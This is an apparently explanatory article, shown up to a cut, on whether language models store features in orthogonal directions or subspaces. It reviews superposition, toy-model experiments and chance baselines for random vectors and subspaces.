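# Do Neural Networks Keep Their Features in Orthogonal Subspaces?

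## Features, directions and subspaces

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers commonly assume that a network encodes properties of its input, such as the language or mood of a text, as directions in a high-dimensional space. Many also claim that the directions for unrelated properties are at right angles to one another, so that one property can change without disturbing the rest. This claim is difficult to test, partly because two random vectors in such a space are nearly at right angles anyway.

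### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The list it computes at one place in the network for one input is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is also a vector, which is a point (or an arrow from the origin) in d-dimensional space.

Most language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running activation for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this activation the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes an output and adds it to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.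 It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates. The stream is also wide enough for different components to use different parts of it. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. Space is still scarce, since by Elhage and colleagues' count, the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

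### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may encode: whether a text is a question, whether its mood is positive, whether it is about dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so it exists independently of any model. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes features by adding them up. The activation h for a given text is then

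h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

where zᵢ is the value of feature i in that text and aᵢ is the feature's representation vector, the direction added to the activation when the feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's probe vector, which gives the feature's value. Dividing a dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite vectors.

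Suppose a model has only two dimensions and two features. The representation vector of "about cats" is (1, 0) and that of "cheerful" is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, 0.6, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A cheerful text about cats, with both features at value 1, has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Reading the cat feature by taking the dot product with its representation vector gives 1.6 instead of 1. For a cheerful text with no cats, it gives 0.6 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and it would vanish if the vector for "cheerful" were (0, 1). It would also vanish if the cat feature were read with the probe vector (1, −0.75), so a feature's probe vector need not equal its representation vector.

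The linear representation hypothesis has become very popular, but it is still loosely worded. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in addition problems in a spiral.

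A circle does not fit on a single line, so a feature like this needs a subspace, which is a set of directions closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin. The interpretation of the circles is contested because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, a circle can also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into one layer. In either case, the sum above does not restrict the angles between features.

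### Three claims about right angles

Orthogonality is an additional claim, and researchers make it in at least three forms that are easy to confuse:

- Exact orthogonality: every pair of features has a cosine similarity of zero.
- Near-orthogonality: every pair of features has a cosine similarity whose size is below a small tolerance, stated in advance.
- Orthogonal subspaces: features fall into groups, each group has a subspace of its own, and every vector in one group's subspace is orthogonal to every vector in another's. Features within a group may overlap by any amount.

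The confusion affects how people describe the field's assumptions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the linear representation hypothesis assumes concepts "can be orthogonalized for lossless control", which is close to assuming exact orthogonality. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the hypothesis, describes features as almost-orthogonal directions.

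A space of d dimensions can hold at most d exactly orthogonal features. Suppose a weighted sum c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors equals zero. The dot product of this sum with any one of the vectors, vᵢ, is cᵢ times the squared length of vᵢ, because every other term is zero, so cᵢ must be zero. This holds for every i, so no vector in the set is a combination of the others, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such vectors. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore keep at most 4,096 features exactly orthogonal, which seems too few for the range of concepts that a language model handles.

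Elhage and colleagues (2022) call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. Sparse features rarely interfere with each other because few are active at the same time.

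Superposition involves overlap between feature directions, so it can't be diagnosed just from single neurons responding to several unrelated properties, as many do. Shi and colleagues give the example of two orthogonal features, each aligned with one neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still orthogonal and no information is lost. The mismatch between neurons and features may also be smaller than researchers long assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons described the models they studied as sparsely as the learned features designed to replace neurons.

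The overlap that superposition forces on a network can be very small. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with n greater than d, the largest cosine similarity (ignoring its sign) must be at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

a result known as the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this comes to 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees. Near-orthogonality is thus a far weaker demand than exact orthogonality, and the number of directions that can meet it grows exponentially with the dimension. The cost is that small overlaps add up. Garg and colleagues show that if all cosine similarities are below μ, and at most k features are active with values no larger than 1, then reading a feature along its own unit-length representation vector gives an error below kμ. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 20 active features, the guarantee is only that the error stays below 1, which is as large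 as the feature itself. Whether a given tolerance is small enough depends on how many features are active together.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, state the orthogonal-subspaces claim most clearly. In their account, a group consists of features that exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", for example, it cannot be any other token, so the features for all its possible values can share one subspace. Three dimensions are enough for a small example. Place features A, B and C in a horizontal plane at 120 degrees to one another, and feature D on the vertical axis. Their cosine similarities are:

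| Feature and its vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B: (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C: (−0.5, −0.87, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D: (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A alone is active in the plane, with value 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network can remove the two false readings with a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The value of D does not affect these readings. But if A, B and C are all active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish this from all three being absent. Sharing a plane therefore works only if the three features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found similar arrangements in their small trained networks, including one with three features in a triangle in a plane and two more pointing in opposite directions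 along the perpendicular axis.

The orthogonal-subspaces claim holds in this example, even though the features are not exactly orthogonal, or even near-orthogonal at any tolerance up to 0.5. Conversely, if every pair among 10,000 features has a cosine similarity of 0.03, the features are near-orthogonal at a tolerance of 0.05, but they cannot be divided into two or more groups that span orthogonal subspaces. An average of pairwise cosine similarities is therefore not enough to determine whether a network has such subspaces. The claim also needs a condition on the number or size of the groups, because it is trivially true if one group contains every feature.

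### How researchers estimate feature directions

Researchers have to estimate the representation vectors of a trained model. The simplest method, the difference of means, takes the average activation over texts that have a property and subtracts the average over texts that lack it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the result contains the representation vector of the intended feature, plus a share of every other feature whose average differs between the two sets. If the texts about cats are also more cheerful than the rest, the estimated cat direction will contain some of the cheerful direction. Two estimated directions can therefore overlap even when the underlying features are orthogonal.

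A trained probe is a classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict the property from the activation. Its weights form a probe vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two sets. A trained probe uses all the examples and can find a direction that separates them better. However, when Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two methods on true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*, they found them about equally accurate, but the difference of means picked out directions with more causal influence on the model's outputs. A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but showing that later layers use that information requires an intervention.

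Unlike these two methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to name the property beforehand. It is a small network trained to reproduce activations through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. From an activation h it computes the unit values s = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as a ReLU, then the reconstruction Ds + c. The matrices U and D and the offsets b and c are learned. Training penalises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, and either penalises or limits the number of active units. Each column of D is a candidate representation vector, and the matching row of U acts as a probe vector. The researcher chooses the number of units, so that number does not measure how many features the model has.

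### Reading a feature and changing it

If a model kept groups of features in orthogonal subspaces, an analyst could project an activation onto one subspace and see only that group's contribution. Huang and Hahn compare such subspaces to the variables of a computer program, each of which takes one value at a time. Editing would also be simpler, because adding a vector from one subspace would not change the activation's component in any other.

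Current methods for changing a model's behaviour do not achieve this separation. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, to make a behaviour stronger or weaker. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors by the difference of means and measured their effects on 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. Random vectors had almost no effect. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, measures such side effects as "entanglement". Steering a model's tendency to refuse requests produced 12.9 percentage points of entanglement with social behaviours, compared with 4.2 points for steering hallucination.

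The angles between steering vectors predicted these side effects poorly. In the experiments of Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in coupling, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. This is partly because cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity near zero at one layer is therefore weak evidence that an edit will leave other behaviours unchanged. The features themselves could still be orthogonal, since the steering vectors may be mixtures of several features and later layers can combine features that an earlier layer kept separate.

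## Why a network might keep features orthogonal

Training rewards a network for accurate outputs and does not directly reward orthogonal features. Any explanation for orthogonality must therefore show how overlap between features would make the outputs worse. The proposed explanations predict different kinds of orthogonality for different pairs of features.

### The interference argument

The usual explanation starts from interference. If a later layer reads feature i with the probe vector pᵢ, the reading is

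pᵢ·h = (pᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (pᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the sum collects what the other active features add to it. Getting from this formula to orthogonal features takes three premises:

- The network reads each feature along its own representation vector (pᵢ = aᵢ), so any overlap between aᵢ and aⱼ enters the reading.
- Training penalises the resulting errors.
- A nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, removes false readings of absent features, so the remaining errors arise mostly when overlapping features are active together.

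If all three hold, training pushes apart features that often occur together and tolerates overlap between features that rarely do. The nonlinear step greatly reduces the errors this overlap causes. Suppose two independent features point in opposite directions and each is active 5% of the time. A linear readout is wrong whenever either feature is active, in about 10% of inputs. With a ReLU, the readout is wrong only when both are active, in 0.25% of inputs.

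The premise about reading is a simplification, because separate probe vectors can read features whose representation vectors nearly coincide. Garg and colleagues show that they cannot do this when the probe and representation vectors all have lengths near 1.

Even if every premise holds, a network with more features than dimensions cannot avoid overlap. For n representation vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the matrix of all their dot products has diagonal entries that sum to n and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of n gives the central bound in Shi and colleagues' survey, which is that the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs sum to at least n(n − d)/d. For five features in two dimensions this is 7.5, which a regular pentagon attains exactly. The bound applies only to the total, so training can still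 affect which pairs overlap.

### The toy model of 2022

The small networks of Elhage and colleagues (2022) show how training makes that choice. The input x is a list of n feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network turns x into an activation h with d dimensions, and h into a reconstruction x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the representation vector of feature i, and b is a list of learned offsets. The model reads features using the transpose of W, so the premise about reading holds by construction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each feature i by its importance Iᵢ.

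Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as they overlap. In this linear version, the network never gains by representing more than d features. With the ReLU and a single active feature of value 1, the second sum becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now add nothing to the sum. A negative offset also removes the contribution of small positive overlaps, though it weakens the true signal as well.

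When Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important, independent features to networks with 30 dimensions, the networks stored features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension, over a wide range of sparsity. At other sparsity levels, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, often in mutually orthogonal subspaces. They suggested that keeping these groups orthogonal helps because it limits how many features can interfere at once.

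They then made features depend on one another. In some experiments, the features in a set were always active together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the features in each pair at right angles. With three pairs, it didn't have room to do this and placed the two features in each pair side by side. When the features were active more often, the network merged each pair into a single direction that represented only the sum of the two features. In other experiments, only one feature in a set could be active at a time, and the network pointed the features in opposite directions.

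A larger network had ten dimensions to represent twenty features, divided into two sets of ten. Features in the same set always occurred together, and features in different sets were statistically independent. The vectors within each set were nearly orthogonal, so most of the overlap was between the sets. This is almost the reverse of the common statement that networks store unrelated features at right angles. The interference argument concerns how often features are active together, and two features with unrelated meanings may be active together often or hardly ever.

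Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their model, and later work has confirmed this. Shi and colleagues describe a version with a quadratic loss that favours one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU network forms small separate shapes, so the separate orthogonal blocks depend on the loss.

Scale matters too. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU model on 10,000 independent features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented only some of the features and shrank the vectors of the rest almost to zero. Wider networks represented them all, and the width needed to do so grew roughly in proportion to the number of features active together. Guo and colleagues predicted the loss by treating interference as random noise and setting the average squared cosine similarity to its smallest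 possible value, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), without needing to model triangles or pentagons.

That value is only slightly below 1/d, the value for random directions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine similarity is at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. With this many features, the pressure against interference can barely make the average pair more orthogonal than chance would, but it can still have a large effect on particular pairs.

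### Features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusivity is a more basic condition for superposition than sparsity. Sparsity makes every pair of features less likely to occur together, whereas exclusivity rules out particular pairs. A group of mutually exclusive features can therefore share a subspace. Features from different groups do occur together, so by the interference argument the groups' subspaces should be orthogonal.

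They tested this with the equations of the 2022 model, using 12 dimensions and 40 features in two groups of 20. For each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. The trained network left 5.9% of the variance in the features unexplained. The dot product of any two features from different groups was zero, and each group occupied five dimensions.

The frequencies help explain this result. Each feature is active in 3.75% of inputs, so two given features from different groups occur together in 0.14%. Any two of forty fully independent features with the same frequency would occur together just as rarely. Grouping changes only the pairs within a group, which never occur together. Since some overlap is unavoidable, it raises the network's loss least when it is between features in the same group.

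The experiment is evidence for orthogonal subspaces but against orthogonal features. Each group has 20 features in five dimensions, so the Welch bound requires at least one pair in each group to have an absolute cosine similarity of at least about 0.40. The features in a group therefore cannot all be nearly orthogonal unless the tolerance is very loose.

Huang and Hahn also varied the groups, the width and how often a whole group was inactive:

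| Group sizes | Dimensions | Group inactive | Variance unexplained | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 0.059 | Groups orthogonal |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 0.035 | Groups overlap weakly |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 0.166 | The two groups of 15 overlap |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 0.066 | Groups orthogonal |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | 0.016 | Some features within groups also orthogonal |
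| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 0.033 | Groups orthogonal |

Orthogonal subspaces with overlapping features inside them thus appear under intermediate conditions. The groups must be active together often enough for overlap between the groups to increase the network's error substantially; when each is inactive 75% of the time, both are active in only 6% of inputs. The network must also have enough dimensions to separate the groups but not enough to separate all the features.

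It is uncertain whether language models meet these conditions. Huang and Hahn consider exclusive groups pervasive, but they support this with examples rather than a count. Variables such as the subject of a sentence (Alice or Bob) and the sum of two digits take only one value at a time, so their values are exclusive by definition. Many other properties are not exclusive, since a text can be about both law and medicine, or be both formal and cheerful. The answer also depends on how one defines a feature. "This token is January" excludes "this token is February", but a passage that mentions January is more likely than most to mention February. The groups are also not independent of each other in real text, where the previous token helps a lot in predicting the current one. Huang and Hahn designed a method to recover the groups from activations alone, which offers a more direct test.

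### When overlap is useful

Partial correlation is probably normal in language, and it can reverse the argument for orthogonality. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the 2022 network on real text instead of synthetic features. Each of 10,000 features recorded whether a particular word occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text, so the words kept their natural correlations and the researchers still knew the true features.

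In this setting, overlap between correlated features often improved the reconstruction, an effect Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent dimensions, and the network could hardly reconstruct any of these words when it was the only active feature. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance in each word, because the features of related words contributed to its reconstruction. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it. When similar passages did not contain the word, the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed false activations.

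The features for the months formed a circle that matched their pattern of co-occurrence, with January nearer to December than to August. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear readout recovered 98% of their variance. The overlap between these features carried information, so training penalised it much less than is assumed in the interference argument.

This seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues' finding that networks tend to keep correlated features orthogonal. Much of the difference is explained by how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With 12, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. In the networks trained on text, the months also became closer to orthogonal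 as the width grew, and Roman numerals did so at larger widths.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours overlap. Keeping n features apart and filtering out their interference takes vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about n. Storing only the d strongest patterns of correlation reduces that total to d. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay to a network with 800 dimensions, semantic clusters that had faded reappeared. The angle between two features therefore depends on the network's width, the penalty on weights and how much of the data a few shared patterns can explain, as well as on the features' correlation.

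Correlations between inputs make the geometry more reproducible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports on ten networks trained from different random starts, comparing the cosine similarities between the same pairs of features in each. With uncorrelated inputs, these patterns correlated at only 0.17 to 0.18 across networks, so which features overlapped was largely arbitrary. When all the inputs were correlated, the figure rose to between 0.80 and 0.92.

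### Tracking several unknowns at once

Another argument for orthogonal subspaces does not depend on features being sparse or exclusive. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues consider text generated by several hidden processes running side by side. To predict the next token, a model has to track what the text so far reveals about the state of each process. The experiments used five processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Their outputs combined into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the data marked the separate parts.

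A complete description of the joint state of the five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. But if the processes are independent once the tokens are known, the model can track each one separately in two dimensions, ten in total, without losing any information. The trained transformers tracked them separately. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations, and networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint description, behaved similarly.

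The subspaces for the five processes were approximately orthogonal. Shai and colleagues found that their dimensions added up to 14 when measured separately, compared with 12 when measured together. The subspaces overlapped much less than in untrained networks, but only in the two leading directions of each subspace. Within a subspace, the angles between activations reflected how similar their predictions were. Shai and colleagues conclude that a network would not make all concepts orthogonal even with enough dimensions to do so, contrary to a common assumption behind sparse autoencoders.

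They also made the processes dependent by replacing some tokens with random ones, so that tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near that number when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. Networks can therefore favor separate subspaces even when the processes are moderately dependent, at least in small transformers trained on synthetic data.

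However, ten linearly independent directions hold the same information whatever the angles between them, so the saving in dimensions does not explain orthogonality. Shai and colleagues found orthogonality by experiment, and something else, perhaps interference, must explain it.

### The argument from training dynamics

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derive orthogonality from how language models learn probabilities in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They describe language with a set of yes-or-no concepts, and each combination of concepts has its own token. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open. The model assigns a vector f to each context and an unembedding vector g to each token, and the token's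 probability in that context is proportional to exp(f·g).

The log odds of "queen" against "king" are f·(g_queen − g_king). Suppose a context leaves both gender and language open, and is then changed to establish that the next word is English. If gender and language are independent, the odds stay the same, so the dot product does too. The change in f must therefore be orthogonal to g_queen − g_king.

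This right angle is between a change of context for one concept and a difference between tokens for another. To get a right angle between the token differences of two concepts, Jiang and colleagues must also assume that each concept's change of context and token difference point the same way. They argue that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, encourages this. When a context settles a concept, the opposite value has a probability of zero, which the model can only approach by making the dot product ever larger. They prove that this process aligns the two vectors in a simplified problem with one concept, where the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long.

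The full result depends on strong assumptions. Every combination of concepts must be possible and have its own token, the training data must cover all contexts, and the model must have learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real language models may violate the one-to-one match between concept combinations and tokens, and the alignment between contexts and tokens. The proof also uses the ordinary dot product, whereas an argument based on concepts that can each vary without changing the others leads to a different inner product.

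Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. The context and token directions for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, and different concepts were nearly orthogonal. But this happened whether or not the concepts depended on each other, so independence cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that training makes the vectors long while the dot products between different concepts stay small, which pushes the cosine similarities towards zero. Because every concept had a dimension available, the simulations leave out the competition for space that the interference argument depends on.

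Jiang and colleagues compared token differences for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open-weight language model from Meta, and found that different concepts were almost orthogonal. Contexts and tokens were only partly aligned. For example, changing a context from French to Spanish shifted its representation in a direction that matched the related token differences better than the others, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations. The near-orthogonality is weak support for the theory, because unrelated vectors in a space with as many dimensions as LLaMA-2's are almost orthogonal without any training.

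## How orthogonal unrelated vectors are by chance

Near-right angles between features are evidence about training only if they are closer to 90 degrees, or more numerous, than they would be among vectors that training did not arrange. The amount of orthogonality expected among such vectors is the chance baseline, and researchers have disputed in print whether some well-known cases of orthogonality in language models exceed it. The baseline depends on the number of dimensions, how evenly the vectors use them, whether the comparison is between directions or subspaces, and how accurately researchers have estimated those directions or subspaces.

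### Two random directions

The simplest baseline is the overlap between two independent vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, derives their typical overlap from symmetry. Rotating both vectors together does not change their dot product, so we can rotate them until the first is (1, 0, …, 0). The dot product, which equals the cosine similarity for vectors of length 1, is then x₁, the first coordinate of the second vector. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The squares x₁² + … + x_d² add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine similarity therefore has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

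Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution. The probability density of a cosine c is proportional to

(1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines between −1 and 1 are equally likely. In high dimensions the expression is close to exp(−dc²/2), which is a normal distribution with variance 1/d. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this limit to Émile Borel.

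| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range containing 95% of angles | Pairs with a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 18° to 162° | 5% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 86° to 94° | 83% |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 87.5° to 92.5° | 98% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88° to 92° | 99.9% |

Two concepts with a cosine of 0.03 in a 4,096-dimensional model are near-orthogonal at a tolerance of 0.05, but so are 999 in 1,000 random pairs. An angle near 90 degrees can even be evidence that two things are unrelated. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two small language models trained from different random starts, found that their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, and concluded that the two sets were indistinguishable from unrelated directions.

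### The largest overlap in a large set

Studies of learned features often search thousands of vectors for the pairs that overlap most. The baseline for such a search is higher, because a large set contains some unusual pairs by luck. For one random pair, the probability of a cosine at least as large as ε, ignoring its sign, is at most

2 exp(−dε²/2)

Ten thousand vectors form about 50 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose cosine reaches ε in absolute value is at most 100 million times exp(−dε²/2). In 2,048 dimensions, this bound falls to 1 when ε is √(2 ln(10⁸)/2048), or 0.134. Cai and colleagues derive a sharper result, in which d times the largest squared cosine is close to 4 ln n − ln ln n for n vectors. This puts the largest cosine at about 0.130, an angle of about 82.5 degrees. A cosine of 0.13 would be almost six standard deviations from zero for a single pair chosen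 in advance, but it is about what chance produces as the largest of 50 million values.

The largest overlaps can also be better evidence of learned orthogonality than the average overlap, because the average can fall only slightly below chance when features far outnumber dimensions. By the Welch bound, the largest cosine among 10,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions must be at least 0.020, while among random vectors it is about 0.13. If no two of a network's 10,000 feature vectors overlapped by more than 0.05, the typical pair would still look much like a random one. But random vectors would produce about 1.2 million pairs above 0.05, so finding none would be overwhelming evidence that the network's vectors were not random.

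### Why exponentially many directions fit

The same calculation shows how many near-orthogonal directions a space can hold. Choose M random vectors. They form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance ε is less than M² exp(−dε²/2). If M is no larger than

exp(dε²/4)

this probability is below 1. Some choice of M vectors must then keep every pair within the tolerance. Because the dimension is in the exponent, doubling it squares the number of vectors:

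| Dimensions | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 6 | 2,164 |
| 2,048 | 3 | 167 | 780 million |
| 4,096 | 12 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

These are lower limits, and at strict tolerances they are too low to be useful. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 exactly orthogonal vectors, far more than the 12 that the argument guarantees at a tolerance of 0.05. The argument guarantees more vectors than there are dimensions only when the tolerance is at least about six times 1/√d. The common claim that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many features is therefore correct for any fixed tolerance as the dimension grows, but at the widths of actual models it may hold only if overlaps of 0.1 or more are allowed. Svozil adds that the count describes the available directions and does not prove that a trained model uses them.

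When directions are random, the error in reading a feature is also usually smaller than in the worst case, because the errors from other active features partly cancel. Svozil shows that if k features of equal strength are active in d dimensions and their overlaps are random, the root-mean-square error in reading one feature along its own direction is √((k − 1)/d). In 2,048 dimensions, this is about 10% of the signal with 20 active features and 49% with 500, at which point reading becomes unreliable.

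*Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (Demski, Ustun and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that gives each word a fixed random vector, then represents a word by adding up the random vectors of the words that occurred near it, with some adjustments for word order. Because the random vectors are nearly orthogonal, a dot product with one of them approximately recovers how often that word occurred nearby. With 512 dimensions and a billion bytes of Wikipedia text, the system solved 46.5% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 41.7% for the 2013 version of Word2Vec, a neural method that learns its vectors. Word2Vec did better when both used the whole of Wikipedia. Since near-orthogonality can be useful without being produced by training, we can't conclude that a network learned it just because the network benefits from it.

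### Random subspaces overlap much more

The symmetry argument also applies to subspaces. We can rotate the space so that a q-dimensional subspace coincides with the first q coordinates. The square of each coordinate of a random vector of length 1 averages 1/d, so on average q/d of the vector's squared length lies in the subspace. For 64 dimensions out of 768, this is 8.3%.

Comparing two subspaces requires several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on, for as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Two subspaces are orthogonal only if all their principal angles are 90 degrees.

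Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives how these angles are distributed when the dimensions are large. For two random subspaces that each fill a fraction α of the space, with α at most one half, the smallest angle has a cosine close to

2√(α(1 − α))

With 64 dimensions out of 768, α is 1/12 and the cosine is 0.553, an angle of about 56 degrees. Aubrun's formula holds in the limit of infinite dimension, but Collins's *Product of random projections, Jacobi ensembles and universality problems* gives the exact distribution for finite dimensions.

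| Size of each random subspace in 768 dimensions | Share of a random vector's squared length captured | Smallest principal angle |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.3% | 56° |
| 128 | 17% | 42° |
| 256 | 33% | 19° |
| 384 | 50% | 0° |

The smallest angle, or first principal angle, is so far from 90 degrees because it is the angle between the best-aligned pair among the infinitely many directions in each subspace. When the subspaces are small relative to the space, the cosine of this angle is about 2√q times the typical cosine between two random directions. The effect is weaker in wider models but still large. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces have a smallest angle of about 70 degrees in 2,048 dimensions and 76 degrees in 4,096.

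Near-perfect orthogonality is much stronger evidence when it holds between large subspaces than when it holds between two directions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have an 83% chance of a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. For all 64 principal angles between two random 64-dimensional subspaces to have cosines below 0.05, the squared cosines would have to sum to less than 64 × 0.05², or 0.16. The expected sum is 64 × 64/768, or about 5.3, and the chance of a sum as low as 0.16 is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

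This advantage disappears if a study averages the cosines between individual basis vectors of the two subspaces. For random subspaces, these cosines have a standard deviation of 0.036, the same as for any other random directions, so the subspaces look nearly orthogonal on average even though the smallest principal angle is 56 degrees. The principal angles, or the sum of their squared cosines, are the right measures for claims about orthogonal subspaces.

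### When vectors use only part of the space

So far, we have assumed that every direction is equally likely. But the activations of real networks vary much more in some directions than in others, and random vectors with the same uneven spread overlap more than evenly spread ones.

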